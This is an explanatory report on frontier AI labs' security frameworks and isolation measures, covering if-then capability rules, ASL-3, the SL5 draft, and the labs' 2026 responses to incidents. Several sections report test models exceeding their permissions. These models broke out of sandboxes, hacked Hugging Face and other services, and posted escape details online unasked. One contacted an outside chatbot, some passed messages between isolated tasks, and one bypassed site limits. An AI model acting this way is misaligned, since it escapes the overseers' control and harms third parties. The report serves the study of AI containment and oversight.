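Most frameworks rely on an if-then rule. The lab names a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving people with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon. If tests suggest that a model has reached the threshold, the lab must strengthen its security before going further. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September.

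By May 2025, Anthropic had a fairly strict version of the rule. If it could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which cover both theft of the weights and misuse by customers. If the security was not ready, Anthropic could use a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as storing the weights on a single-purpose isolated network. If that was impossible, it promised to delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

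The rule takes effect after a test result rather than a breach, so that controls are in place before any harm occurs. It also spares a lab the expense of strong security while its models are still fairly harmless. In the economic argument for waiting, such a test is a warning that hurts nobody. But the warning helps only if the tests are reliable and the lab can build the control in time. An isolated data center takes years to build, and a more capable model may arrive within months.

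The lab also has to follow its own rule when doing so becomes expensive. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and another company official decided whether security was good enough. They had to tell the board before going ahead and would usually ask outside experts for comments, but they did not need the experts' approval. New York's financial firms also certified their own compliance with the state's MFA rule, and some of their certificates were wrong.

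Labs have put some pressure on each other to adopt safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 only twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the twelve policies covered model weight security, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Peer pressure therefore led many companies to write a policy, which is much easier than building an isolated network.

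### ASL-3 as a test of the design

Anthropic put the if-then rule into practice when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below the threshold for weapons but had improved at related biological tasks, so the company began preparing ASL-3 protections for its next model. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some tests, so Anthropic applied the protections without waiting to confirm that the model needed them.

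Several of the more than 100 new controls at Anthropic made daily work harder. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that an employee who needed the weights had to use a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval. The access then expired automatically. Company devices would run only approved software. Some changes to sensitive code needed additional reviews, although Anthropic used Claude to speed up the routine ones.

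An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public history of its policy describes plans for two-person approval, approved-software lists and other ASL-3 controls, many of them already in place (Anthropic, 2026). The company activated the ASL-3 standard seven months later. This is how an if-then rule should work, but most of the controls were ones that a company can install in seven months.

ASL-3 did not include an isolated network. The limits on outbound data were preliminary, and Anthropic expected them to become strict enough over time to make the weights very difficult to steal. It wrote that it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, and that the limits would help it prepare for that.

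The published figures give only a rough idea of the burden ASL-3 imposed. Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks, and the actual share was 5.2 percent. The company said that its code-review measures did not significantly slow its engineers, but gave no estimate for the other controls. ASL-3 is good evidence that a lab will accept moderate inconvenience because of a forecast, but weak evidence that it would accept an air gap for the same reason.

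The standard also excluded some of the most dangerous attackers, namely governments that specifically targeted Anthropic and about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that further tests should confirm that the model would not make these attackers much more dangerous.

On 14 May 2025, days before the release, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its standard covered. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone with standing access to systems that process the weights, or able to request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to steal a model, though it still covered theft by employees without such access.

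Anthropic described this as a minor revision. Critics suspected that the company changed the wording because it could not meet the old version in time. The timing is consistent with this but does not prove it. Critics also argued that a standard that excludes so many insiders must be weak against hackers too, because a hacker can take over an insider's account. This criticism is partly unfair, because the standard still covered attacks on employees' devices, and two-person approval makes a single stolen account less useful. Two-person approval would not help much against two colleagues working together.

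Some of the controls also had gaps when the standard took effect. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the remaining tasks, but did not say how many exceptions there were or whom they covered.

The if-then rule led Anthropic to add controls before any known theft of its weights. But the company narrowed the standard just before it had to comply, which a firm facing an outside regulator could not have done alone.

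Similarly, OpenAI added security controls a month later, in June 2025, as its models approached its threshold for help with biological threats. That year's restrictions on its staff also followed the suspicion that DeepSeek had copied its models, so the forecast that its models would reach the threshold was probably not the only trigger.

### What five labs promised

Some labs' current promises are much more specific than others'. The entries for Meta and xAI describe their policies as of December 2025.

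| Lab | What triggers stronger security | What the lab promises | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | Recommends about SL4 for more dangerous abilities, but does not promise it |
| OpenAI | A "High" or "Critical" ability | Security controls at High, and safeguards during development at Critical | Does not specify which attackers the controls must stop |
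| Google DeepMind | Help with weapons, hacking or manipulation | SL2 with additions | May decide that other security is adequate |
| Google DeepMind | Speeding up or automating AI research | SL3 for speeding up, SL4 for automating | Same, and SL4 should apply to the whole industry |
| Meta | Unique help in carrying out a catastrophic attack | Protection of weights, and a halt to development if it cannot reduce a critical risk | A model that adds little to existing tools may not count |
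| xAI | Mainly scores on tests | Protection of weights | No conditions for halting development |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends the most explicit security levels. In April 2026 the company raised its standard for dangerous misuse from SL2 to "Security level 2+". The additions may include a team that watches for insider threats, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and sandboxes for handling untrusted data. Google DeepMind (2025) said it applies security measures before a model reaches a threshold. However, the company may instead accept its existing security if that matches what other developers apply to similar models, so it could use a low industry standard to justify its own.

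OpenAI has been more specific about containment. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model with a Critical ability during development, even if the company never plans to release it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. It lists encrypted weights, approval by more than one person, and limits on how fast anyone can query unreleased models. It also describes model execution as "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", which means models should not be able to contact outside systems freely.

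This was the clearest statement about isolation in any of the five labs' policies. The Hugging Face intrusion followed that summer. The statement may still have been accurate, because a sandbox can exist and still have an undiscovered flaw. But customers and regulators who read it in May could not have known how well the sandbox would hold. In August the company said it was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

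### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its framework on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did, though they let it lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones. The new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and security of about SL4 on RAND's scale is in the second group.

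Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If a careful lab paused to build better security while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its influence and ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

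Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached another threshold, the ability to automate some AI research. Crossing that threshold required the company to argue in writing that its models were not pursuing harmful goals of their own, so the rewrite was not an obvious way to avoid building an isolated network. But it removed a general promise shortly before keeping that promise might have become expensive.

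Critics disagreed about how much this mattered. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed commentary, says that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, is less critical in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it will not follow in practice, but it worries that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

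Both reactions are reasonable. An honest policy is more useful for predicting what a lab will do. Judging by this one, Anthropic will not necessarily adopt the most burdensome controls unless its competitors do. The policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow them to take competitors' weaker safeguards into account.

### Whether SL3 is enough

Many critics thought the promises were too weak even if the labs kept them. SL4 is the strongest security level in the five policies, and no lab had firmly committed to it. If a hostile government stole a model that could greatly speed up AI research, the lab could no longer slow down to make its next model safe without risking that the thief would overtake it. Weak security could therefore undermine the lab's other safety work too.

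*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the actual security of frontier labs at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal groups but not governments. The estimate is based on public information rather than inspections, so it could easily be wrong for a particular lab. It also loosely averages controls that meet different levels. For example, Anthropic's approved-software rule is an SL4 control, but its limits on outbound data fell short of SL4 because Anthropic enforced them through network settings rather than the required hardware.

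The essay's most useful argument is that if-then security rules can fail to cover models that only a lab's own staff can use. These include a lab's most capable models, versions with the safeguards removed for testing, and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Some may never go through the tests that trigger stronger security, because the lab does not intend to release them. The essay recommends that labs list all such models and give the riskier ones stronger security by default.

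Google DeepMind partly answers the critics in its framework. It argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons are poorly resourced and unlikely to be able to steal the model. On hacking, it argues that defenders can use AI too, so stronger security may not be worth the "costs to innovation". The argument about biological weapons is sound only if skilled thieves keep the model to themselves, because poorly resourced groups will get it if the thieves publish or sell it.

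The labs' other reply is that stronger security does much less good if only one of them adopts it. This may be true, though it also conveniently excuses each lab from going first. Labs cannot easily observe each other's security, so a promise to match competitors is hard to keep, and each lab can plausibly suspect the others of cutting corners.

### The SL5 Standard

The first draft of the SL5 Standard, dated March 2026 and released online in May, describes what a lab would need to withstand the most capable governments. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for a task force whose technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier labs. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They consider the standard most relevant to a lab whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves.

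Such a lab would train and study its models on an air-gapped network. The network could include buildings in different cities, joined by encrypted links. Data on each link would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose it.

Inside this network, the weights would be in even more isolated areas called Weight Enclaves. Only code that the lab had tested and signed could run there, and a physical limit on outbound data would make it impractical to copy the weights even if every other defence failed. Staff who needed to move more data than the limit allowed would have to carry it on encrypted disks. The paper acknowledges that, because each enclave must be in a single building, labs might be unable to train one model across several sites, or might have to change their methods drastically.

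The standard would also slow researchers' everyday work. Data from the internet would have to wait in a separate holding area until automated tools and human reviewers had checked it for hidden attacks. People could access the network only from secure rooms built to standards for government secrets. Anyone without the highest level of vetting would need an escort to enter these rooms, and no one could work there alone.

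The first draft concentrates on requirements that take years to meet. A lab cannot quickly make an ordinary data center secure, because it needs the right walls, power supply and shielding against stray radio signals. Chips take even more planning. The standard calls for AI chips that protect the model even if an intruder controls the computer they run in, and the chips now on sale do this only in part. Manufacturers need years to add such features, so a lab has to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

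Thiergart and colleagues want labs to prepare for SL5 without adopting it yet, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could activate it within six months of deciding to. This would make an if-then rule for isolation much more practical, because a prepared lab would need about six months' warning that a model was becoming dangerous, whereas an unprepared one might need years. Labs would have to pay for buildings and equipment in advance, but their researchers would avoid most of the daily inconvenience until the danger was close.

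People disagree about whether labs would ever accept SL5. Some who have done high-security work expect its isolation and supply-chain requirements alone to make companies refuse. They have seen organizations ask for the strongest protection, reject the measures it required, and then adopt a weak substitute and call it equivalent. They also doubt that SL5 would stop a determined government for long.

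Supporters reply that developers in military organizations already work on air-gapped networks and find it annoying but manageable. They also argue that isolation would be easier to bear if labs started early. A lab that began now could let people work from home at first while it looked for a secure alternative, such as an office near their homes. If it waited until the danger was urgent, it would have to ban working from home. But programmers increasingly depend on AI tools from outside suppliers, and an isolated lab would have to bring each tool inside the network or do without it, so isolation may become harder every year.

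Security leaders from the labs have at least taken the idea seriously, though advising on a standard takes far less effort than building to it. The draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for their contributions, but notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it. It also leaves large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance link is safe from the most capable governments.

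### Anthropic's hardening drive in April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic accepted much more disruption than it had for ASL-3. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers stopped training new models to work on security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work.

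As a result, Anthropic's computing clusters now blocked all outbound traffic by default. ASL-3 had limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, and the April change also restricted where it could go. Anthropic also cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to weights or customer data, required its internal services to verify each other's identity, and tightened the sandboxes in which its models ran.

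Anthropic says it acted on a forecast. Its newest model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its staff were using AI agents on a scale that its older monitoring could not handle, and it was adding computer systems faster than a security team of fixed size could protect them. But Anthropic had also just suffered two embarrassing leaks. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes both, along with a more serious incident in April.

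| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic publishes its rewritten framework |
| March | A misconfigured publishing system reveals information about Mythos Preview early |
| Later in March | Anthropic accidentally exposes the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool |
| By 2 April | Anthropic has launched ambitious research projects on security |
| Early April | The hardening drive begins |
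| April, on the day of Mythos Preview's limited release | Unauthorized users reportedly reach the model through a contractor's access |
| Early summer | Most teams have met the criteria for returning to their usual work |

The timing suggests that the leaks may have prompted the drive. They did less damage than a theft of weights would have, so they resembled near misses, but they clearly showed that Anthropic could lose control of confidential material by accident. They may also have helped the security team persuade managers to halt other work. Anthropic gave its explanation on 31 August, after disclosing further incidents, when it had a strong reason to emphasize its foresight.

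The choice of controls fits the forecast better than it fits the leaks. Blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters would not have prevented either leak, since one came from a publishing system and the other from an error involving a product's code. A company reacting mainly to those leaks would have concentrated on how it published documents and software. Anthropic instead prepared to defend against thieves and its own AI agents. It had also planned its security research projects before the leaks.

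The forecast is therefore the more likely reason for the choice of controls, while the leaks could explain why the drive started in April and was so large. Either way, the drive counts as proactive, because Anthropic had not suffered a known theft of weights or an attack by an escaped model that the new controls would have prevented.

The unauthorized access to Mythos Preview may have happened just before or just after the drive began, since Anthropic dates the start only to early April. If the access came first and Anthropic knew about it, it could have been another trigger, but if it came later, the drive was too new to be fairly judged by it. The people involved used the model without permission, through access Anthropic had given to a contractor, and did not copy its weights. Blocking outbound traffic inside the company would not have stopped them.

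In the same month, Anthropic made another disruptive decision, this time after finding a fault. Some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized a model for its written reasoning, which the company avoids because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Faulty training tasks were also arriving faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for repair. This was more quality control than security, but it suggests that the company would interrupt its work over a near miss.

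The April drive is the best evidence from before the summer of 2026 that a frontier lab would accept serious inconvenience without first suffering a catastrophe. But it was temporary for most of the people involved, and it concentrated on Anthropic's own systems. It largely missed the tests of models' dangerous abilities, especially those that outside companies ran for Anthropic.

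## How labs isolated their models after the incidents of July to October 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models under test at several organizations acted on outside systems without permission, and some broke into them. OpenAI and Anthropic halted part of their research and isolated their models more strictly. Both published dated accounts of their decisions, so readers can compare how a lab responds to a minor warning, a harmful breach, a competitor's breach and a forecast.

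### OpenAI's warnings before the breach

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were supposed to have no internet access. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion.

Unintended internet access had begun weeks earlier, during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first instance to 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed such access before the end of the month, and the company later concluded that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

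A second warning came on 4 July, when heavy activity by the models knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service. By 8 July, tests of the models' hacking ability were running again, and the models regained internet access that day. They were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. Staff connected the two events the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

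More than six weeks passed between the first unintended access and the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's managers did not knowingly accept the risk for all that time, because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the behaviour seen in May was. The economic case for waiting depends on a firm recognizing its first warning, and here the people with the authority to stop the tests knew only part of what had happened.

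OpenAI also already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not use them in these tests. The company estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That system may have been better than the one available in early July, so the estimate could somewhat overstate how much warning OpenAI would have had at the time.

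### OpenAI's first pause

After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure.

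OpenAI began requiring stronger sandboxes for any work that ran code written by a model. It designed the new network so that a single compromised component would not open a path to the internet or other internal networks. It also removed vulnerable shared services, reduced the number of permanent privileges, and quarantined the weights of the model that had led the intrusion.

OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its earlier models. OpenAI says that when the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. In May and early July, such activity would have continued unless somebody argued for stopping it.

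A forecast added to the pressure on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter isolation requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. The company's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

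Eleven days later, many Astra workloads had still not moved to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work first. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. It was the first OpenAI model to do so.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found signs of a problem within hours and stopped all its cyber tests that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The earliest was in April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's working data.

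The incidents involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500. But labs run cyber tests many thousands of times, so even a rare failure is likely to happen eventually. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. If OpenAI had kept its breach quiet, these incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer.

The first search also missed an incident. A wider review of 481 million transcripts brought the number of models that had reached the open internet to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four cases occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems* reports that the missed incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had gone unnoticed for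 more than half a year, partly because, in its April hardening drive, Anthropic had overlooked tests run by outside companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic had left a similar gap. Each had tested models without the safeguards it applies to released products, because those safeguards would hide what a model can do, so the tests depended heavily on containment. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the correct configuration of the test environment, but the environment was misconfigured in its partner's tests.

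Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It also suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August, both sets of tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training tasks still awaited manual review or better monitoring.

Anthropic made "no internet" the default for cyber tests. The test environment may connect only to the service that runs the model, and somebody must verify this before every evaluation. If the model aggressively probes its surroundings or unexpectedly gains internet access, a new automated monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. The practices include having the model try to escape under close supervision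 before the real test, and checking that each task can be solved, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

The default allows exceptions. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the outside tester must work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its instructions. This leaves some room for judgment in the hardest cases, where a tester also has the strongest reason to want a realistic test.

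Anthropic also moved its own high-risk cyber tests into stronger sandboxes, although it had found no case of a model breaking out of its internal sandboxes and reaching forbidden outside systems. Its models had got out through a connection that someone had left open, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of a sealed sandbox. Anthropic says OpenAI's experience showed the need to harden the sandbox itself. Surveys suggest that other organizations' breaches also influence ordinary firms, but the link between one company's failure and another's control is unusually clear here.

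On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude, which included submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on access to data. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal, but some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and the company briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. In August, the no-internet default had applied only to cyber tests.

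### The UK institute, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a cyber test. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The model did not escape its sandbox, and the institute found no resulting harm. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports 19 unauthorized actions in 10 test runs and attributes them to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

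The model acted through a connection the testers had opened on purpose, so stronger barriers around the test environment would not have prevented its actions. The institute could have removed the connection, which would have made the test less realistic, or watched the model closely enough to stop it. The institute continued to work as an outside tester. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes the institute's tests of whether Astra behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it.

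In July, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a real website during testing, read information and altered a database, according to 程. 程 also names Google among the companies whose models had caused security incidents since the summer.

Much less is known about how Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI isolated their models afterward. The promises in their safety frameworks predate the summer, and a lab may tighten its sandboxes without announcing it, so we can't conclude either that the three companies did nothing or that they followed OpenAI and Anthropic.

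### OpenAI's second pause and the move offline

The incident at OpenAI on 20 September occurred during an ordinary search exercise, not a hacking test. According to 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a research model was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog. When its search stalled, the model found an unapproved route out and contacted an outside chatbot. Restricting the most obviously dangerous tests would not have prevented this.

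OpenAI suspended its main training work until 1 October, a stoppage that 程 puts at 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company aspired to make this documentation a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to formalize the practice.

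On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it no longer allowed frontier models to access the live internet during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to the incidents. 程 reports that one of OpenAI's security engineers had complained of getting five to ten comments on every post asking why the company did not simply disconnect its models. The answer was that models have to practise finding information, operating websites and using software. They can still practise searching and browsing on OpenAI's stored version of the web.

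OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. It reports that they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Disconnecting a model from the internet therefore does not isolate it completely if it still shares equipment with other models.

In most of the communication tests, according to 机器之心, the researchers pointed the models towards a particular channel or supplied a code for using it. The results therefore do not show that models would communicate this way unprompted, although in one test the models received only a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the rest themselves. Most of the channels were slow and hard to exploit. To rule out such communication, an organization might have to give each task its own hardware, which would be much more expensive than blocking a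 network connection.

### What the measures cost

OpenAI's two pauses totaled about 25 days in a little over ten weeks. This does not equal 25 days of lost progress, because the pauses did not stop all research or cover exactly the same work. Some teams repaired and tested the environments during that time, and smaller training runs continued during the hold on the largest one. But the pauses affected the company's most important training, and its engineers then had to adapt or rebuild many other research environments before using them again.

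Monitoring is a continuing expense, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 percent of the computing used by the models being monitored. If those models run on 1,000 chips, the monitors need the equivalent of about 200 more. The percentage varies considerably between kinds of training and testing, and it is not a share of OpenAI's total computing spending.

The disruption Anthropic reported is harder to quantify. It gave up several weeks of higher-risk training and delayed outside tests, and its partners now have to prepare more before each evaluation. Neither company said in its August accounts how much money these measures cost.

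Both labs accepted serious inconvenience, though within limits. By the start of September they had slowed some releases, offered some models to selected partners first and paused some training, but neither had stopped developing frontier models, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out.

### Which trigger led to which measure

The table lists the main decisions by what seems to have prompted each one.

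| Date in 2026 | Lab | Measure | Main trigger | Other likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 July | OpenAI | Repaired an internal service and resumed tests | Near miss | None known |
| From 19 July | OpenAI | Halted risky research runs, paused some training and began stronger isolation | Own harmful breach | Astra forecast, from 7 August |
| 23 July | Anthropic | Searched its test records | Another organization's breach | None known |
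| 23 July | Anthropic | Stopped all cyber tests | Own harmful breach | OpenAI's breach |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Paused Astra work that lacked stricter isolation, and monitored all its tool use | Forecast | Own harmful breach |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | Required monitoring for tool-using training and tests at Sol's level or above | Own harmful breach | Astra forecast |
| By 31 August | Anthropic | Moved high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes | Another organization's breach | Own harmful breach |
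| By 31 August | Anthropic | Made no internet the default for cyber tests, including those by partners | Own harmful breach | OpenAI's breach |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Suspended main training work | Near miss | Hugging Face breach |
| By 11 October | Anthropic | Cut live web access in internal evaluations | Near miss | Own harmful breaches |
| 23 October | OpenAI | Announced training without live internet | Near miss | Hugging Face breach |

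A forecast was the main trigger for only one of the eleven measures. But the list begins in July, so it leaves out earlier precautions such as Anthropic's block on outbound traffic. It is therefore poor evidence of how often labs act on forecasts.

OpenAI disputes that its changes were purely a reaction to the intrusion. It also cites the evidence about Astra, which took no part in the intrusion. However, OpenAI began halting tests on 19 July, almost three weeks before it concluded that Astra might be Critical. That conclusion therefore cannot explain the first halt, though it may have made the restrictions stricter or kept them in place for longer.

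The breach also explains the range of models covered much better than a forecast about Astra does. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, yet it now requires monitoring for tool-using training and tests of all models at Sol's level or above. The forecast would not by itself require this, but the model that led the intrusion was comparable in scale to Sol.

OpenAI's argument is stronger for Astra itself. Its framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and it restricted work on Astra as soon as it could no longer rule out that rating. It would probably have isolated Astra to some extent even without the Hugging Face breach. But that isolation might not have held. OpenAI had tested and approved the sandbox that failed in July, and without the breach it might have trusted a similar one with a more capable model.

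Staff who had just watched a weaker model defeat their defences may also have been more willing to treat Astra's early test results as dangerous. If so, even the measure listed under "forecast" was partly a result of the breach.

### Near misses before and after harm

OpenAI's responses to its near misses became much stricter over the summer. In early July, it repaired the affected service and resumed testing within three days. In September, after another case of unapproved internet access with no reported damage, it suspended its main training work for 11 days and then removed all live internet access from frontier training.

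The most obvious difference is that the Hugging Face breach happened between the two incidents. The breach had shown what unapproved access could lead to, and OpenAI had since clarified who could stop a run and when. But the company also knew more about the September incident as it happened, had a Critical model by then, and was under much closer public scrutiny. The comparison is suggestive, but we can't separate these causes using one company's experience.

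Near misses sometimes led to changes without a breach. In July, OpenAI described an internal model that kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company responded by monitoring the direction of a whole session instead of judging each action separately. This allowed the company to restore limited access to the model.

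Anthropic had received an even clearer warning in April. Its researchers told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a test sandbox, and it succeeded. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model also posted details of its escape online, which the researchers had not asked it to do. Anthropic says it has used its models to look for weaknesses in its training and test sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. But it did not examine its partner's test environment as closely, and the harmful incidents occurred there. A lab can respond to a near miss by strengthening the system that failed and still leave a similar system exposed.

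### Keeping the strongest models internal

By November, some employees doubted that better isolation would make the newest models safe enough to sell. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

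The July breach supports Anthropic's point, since OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. Withholding a model from customers prevents them from misusing it and gives outsiders fewer ways to reach it, but does not limit what the model can reach from inside the company. An internal model may be more dangerous than a released one if researchers give it fewer safeguards and more access to company systems.

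OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats research and internal use as separate stages. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes. Once employees start using a model for their work, the company relies on alignment tests and close monitoring. This is understandable, because a model that cannot reach a company's code and documents is of little use to its staff. But if a company keeps its strongest models internal, they could do more work at the stage where isolation is hardest to maintain.

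### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the July intrusion. METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, independently investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

Anthropic worked on its first three incidents with Irregular, the partner whose test environments were involved. Irregular also conducted its own investigation, though it had an obvious interest in the outcome. Anthropic was also arranging a review by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and some access to the models. As of late July, the plan was for METR to examine the incidents, not to certify the sandboxes Anthropic built afterward.

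The UK institute and Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, evaluated Astra's behaviour before or around the publication of its system card. Their results can help predict whether the model will try to evade its restrictions. Outsiders inspecting the restrictions themselves would instead try to reach the internet from inside OpenAI's training systems and look for exceptions to the rules.

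The most detailed public evidence on the condition of the new barriers is OpenAI's own red-teaming. The company deserves some credit for publishing weaknesses that its models found, which a lab interested only in reassurance might have kept quiet. But it chose the tests, supplied the attackers and decided when the defences were good enough to resume training. It had also tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July.

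## Laws and government orders on isolating frontier models

After the summer's incidents, labs designed their new barriers and did most of the testing themselves. Yet laws on frontier AI already applied in California and the European Union, and Congress was considering another. Such a law may require a lab to isolate its models, or only to publish a security plan and follow it. Its effect also depends on whether it covers models that only a lab's own staff use, since one of these led the Hugging Face intrusion, and on whether anyone outside the lab checks compliance.

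### Laws that came before the incidents

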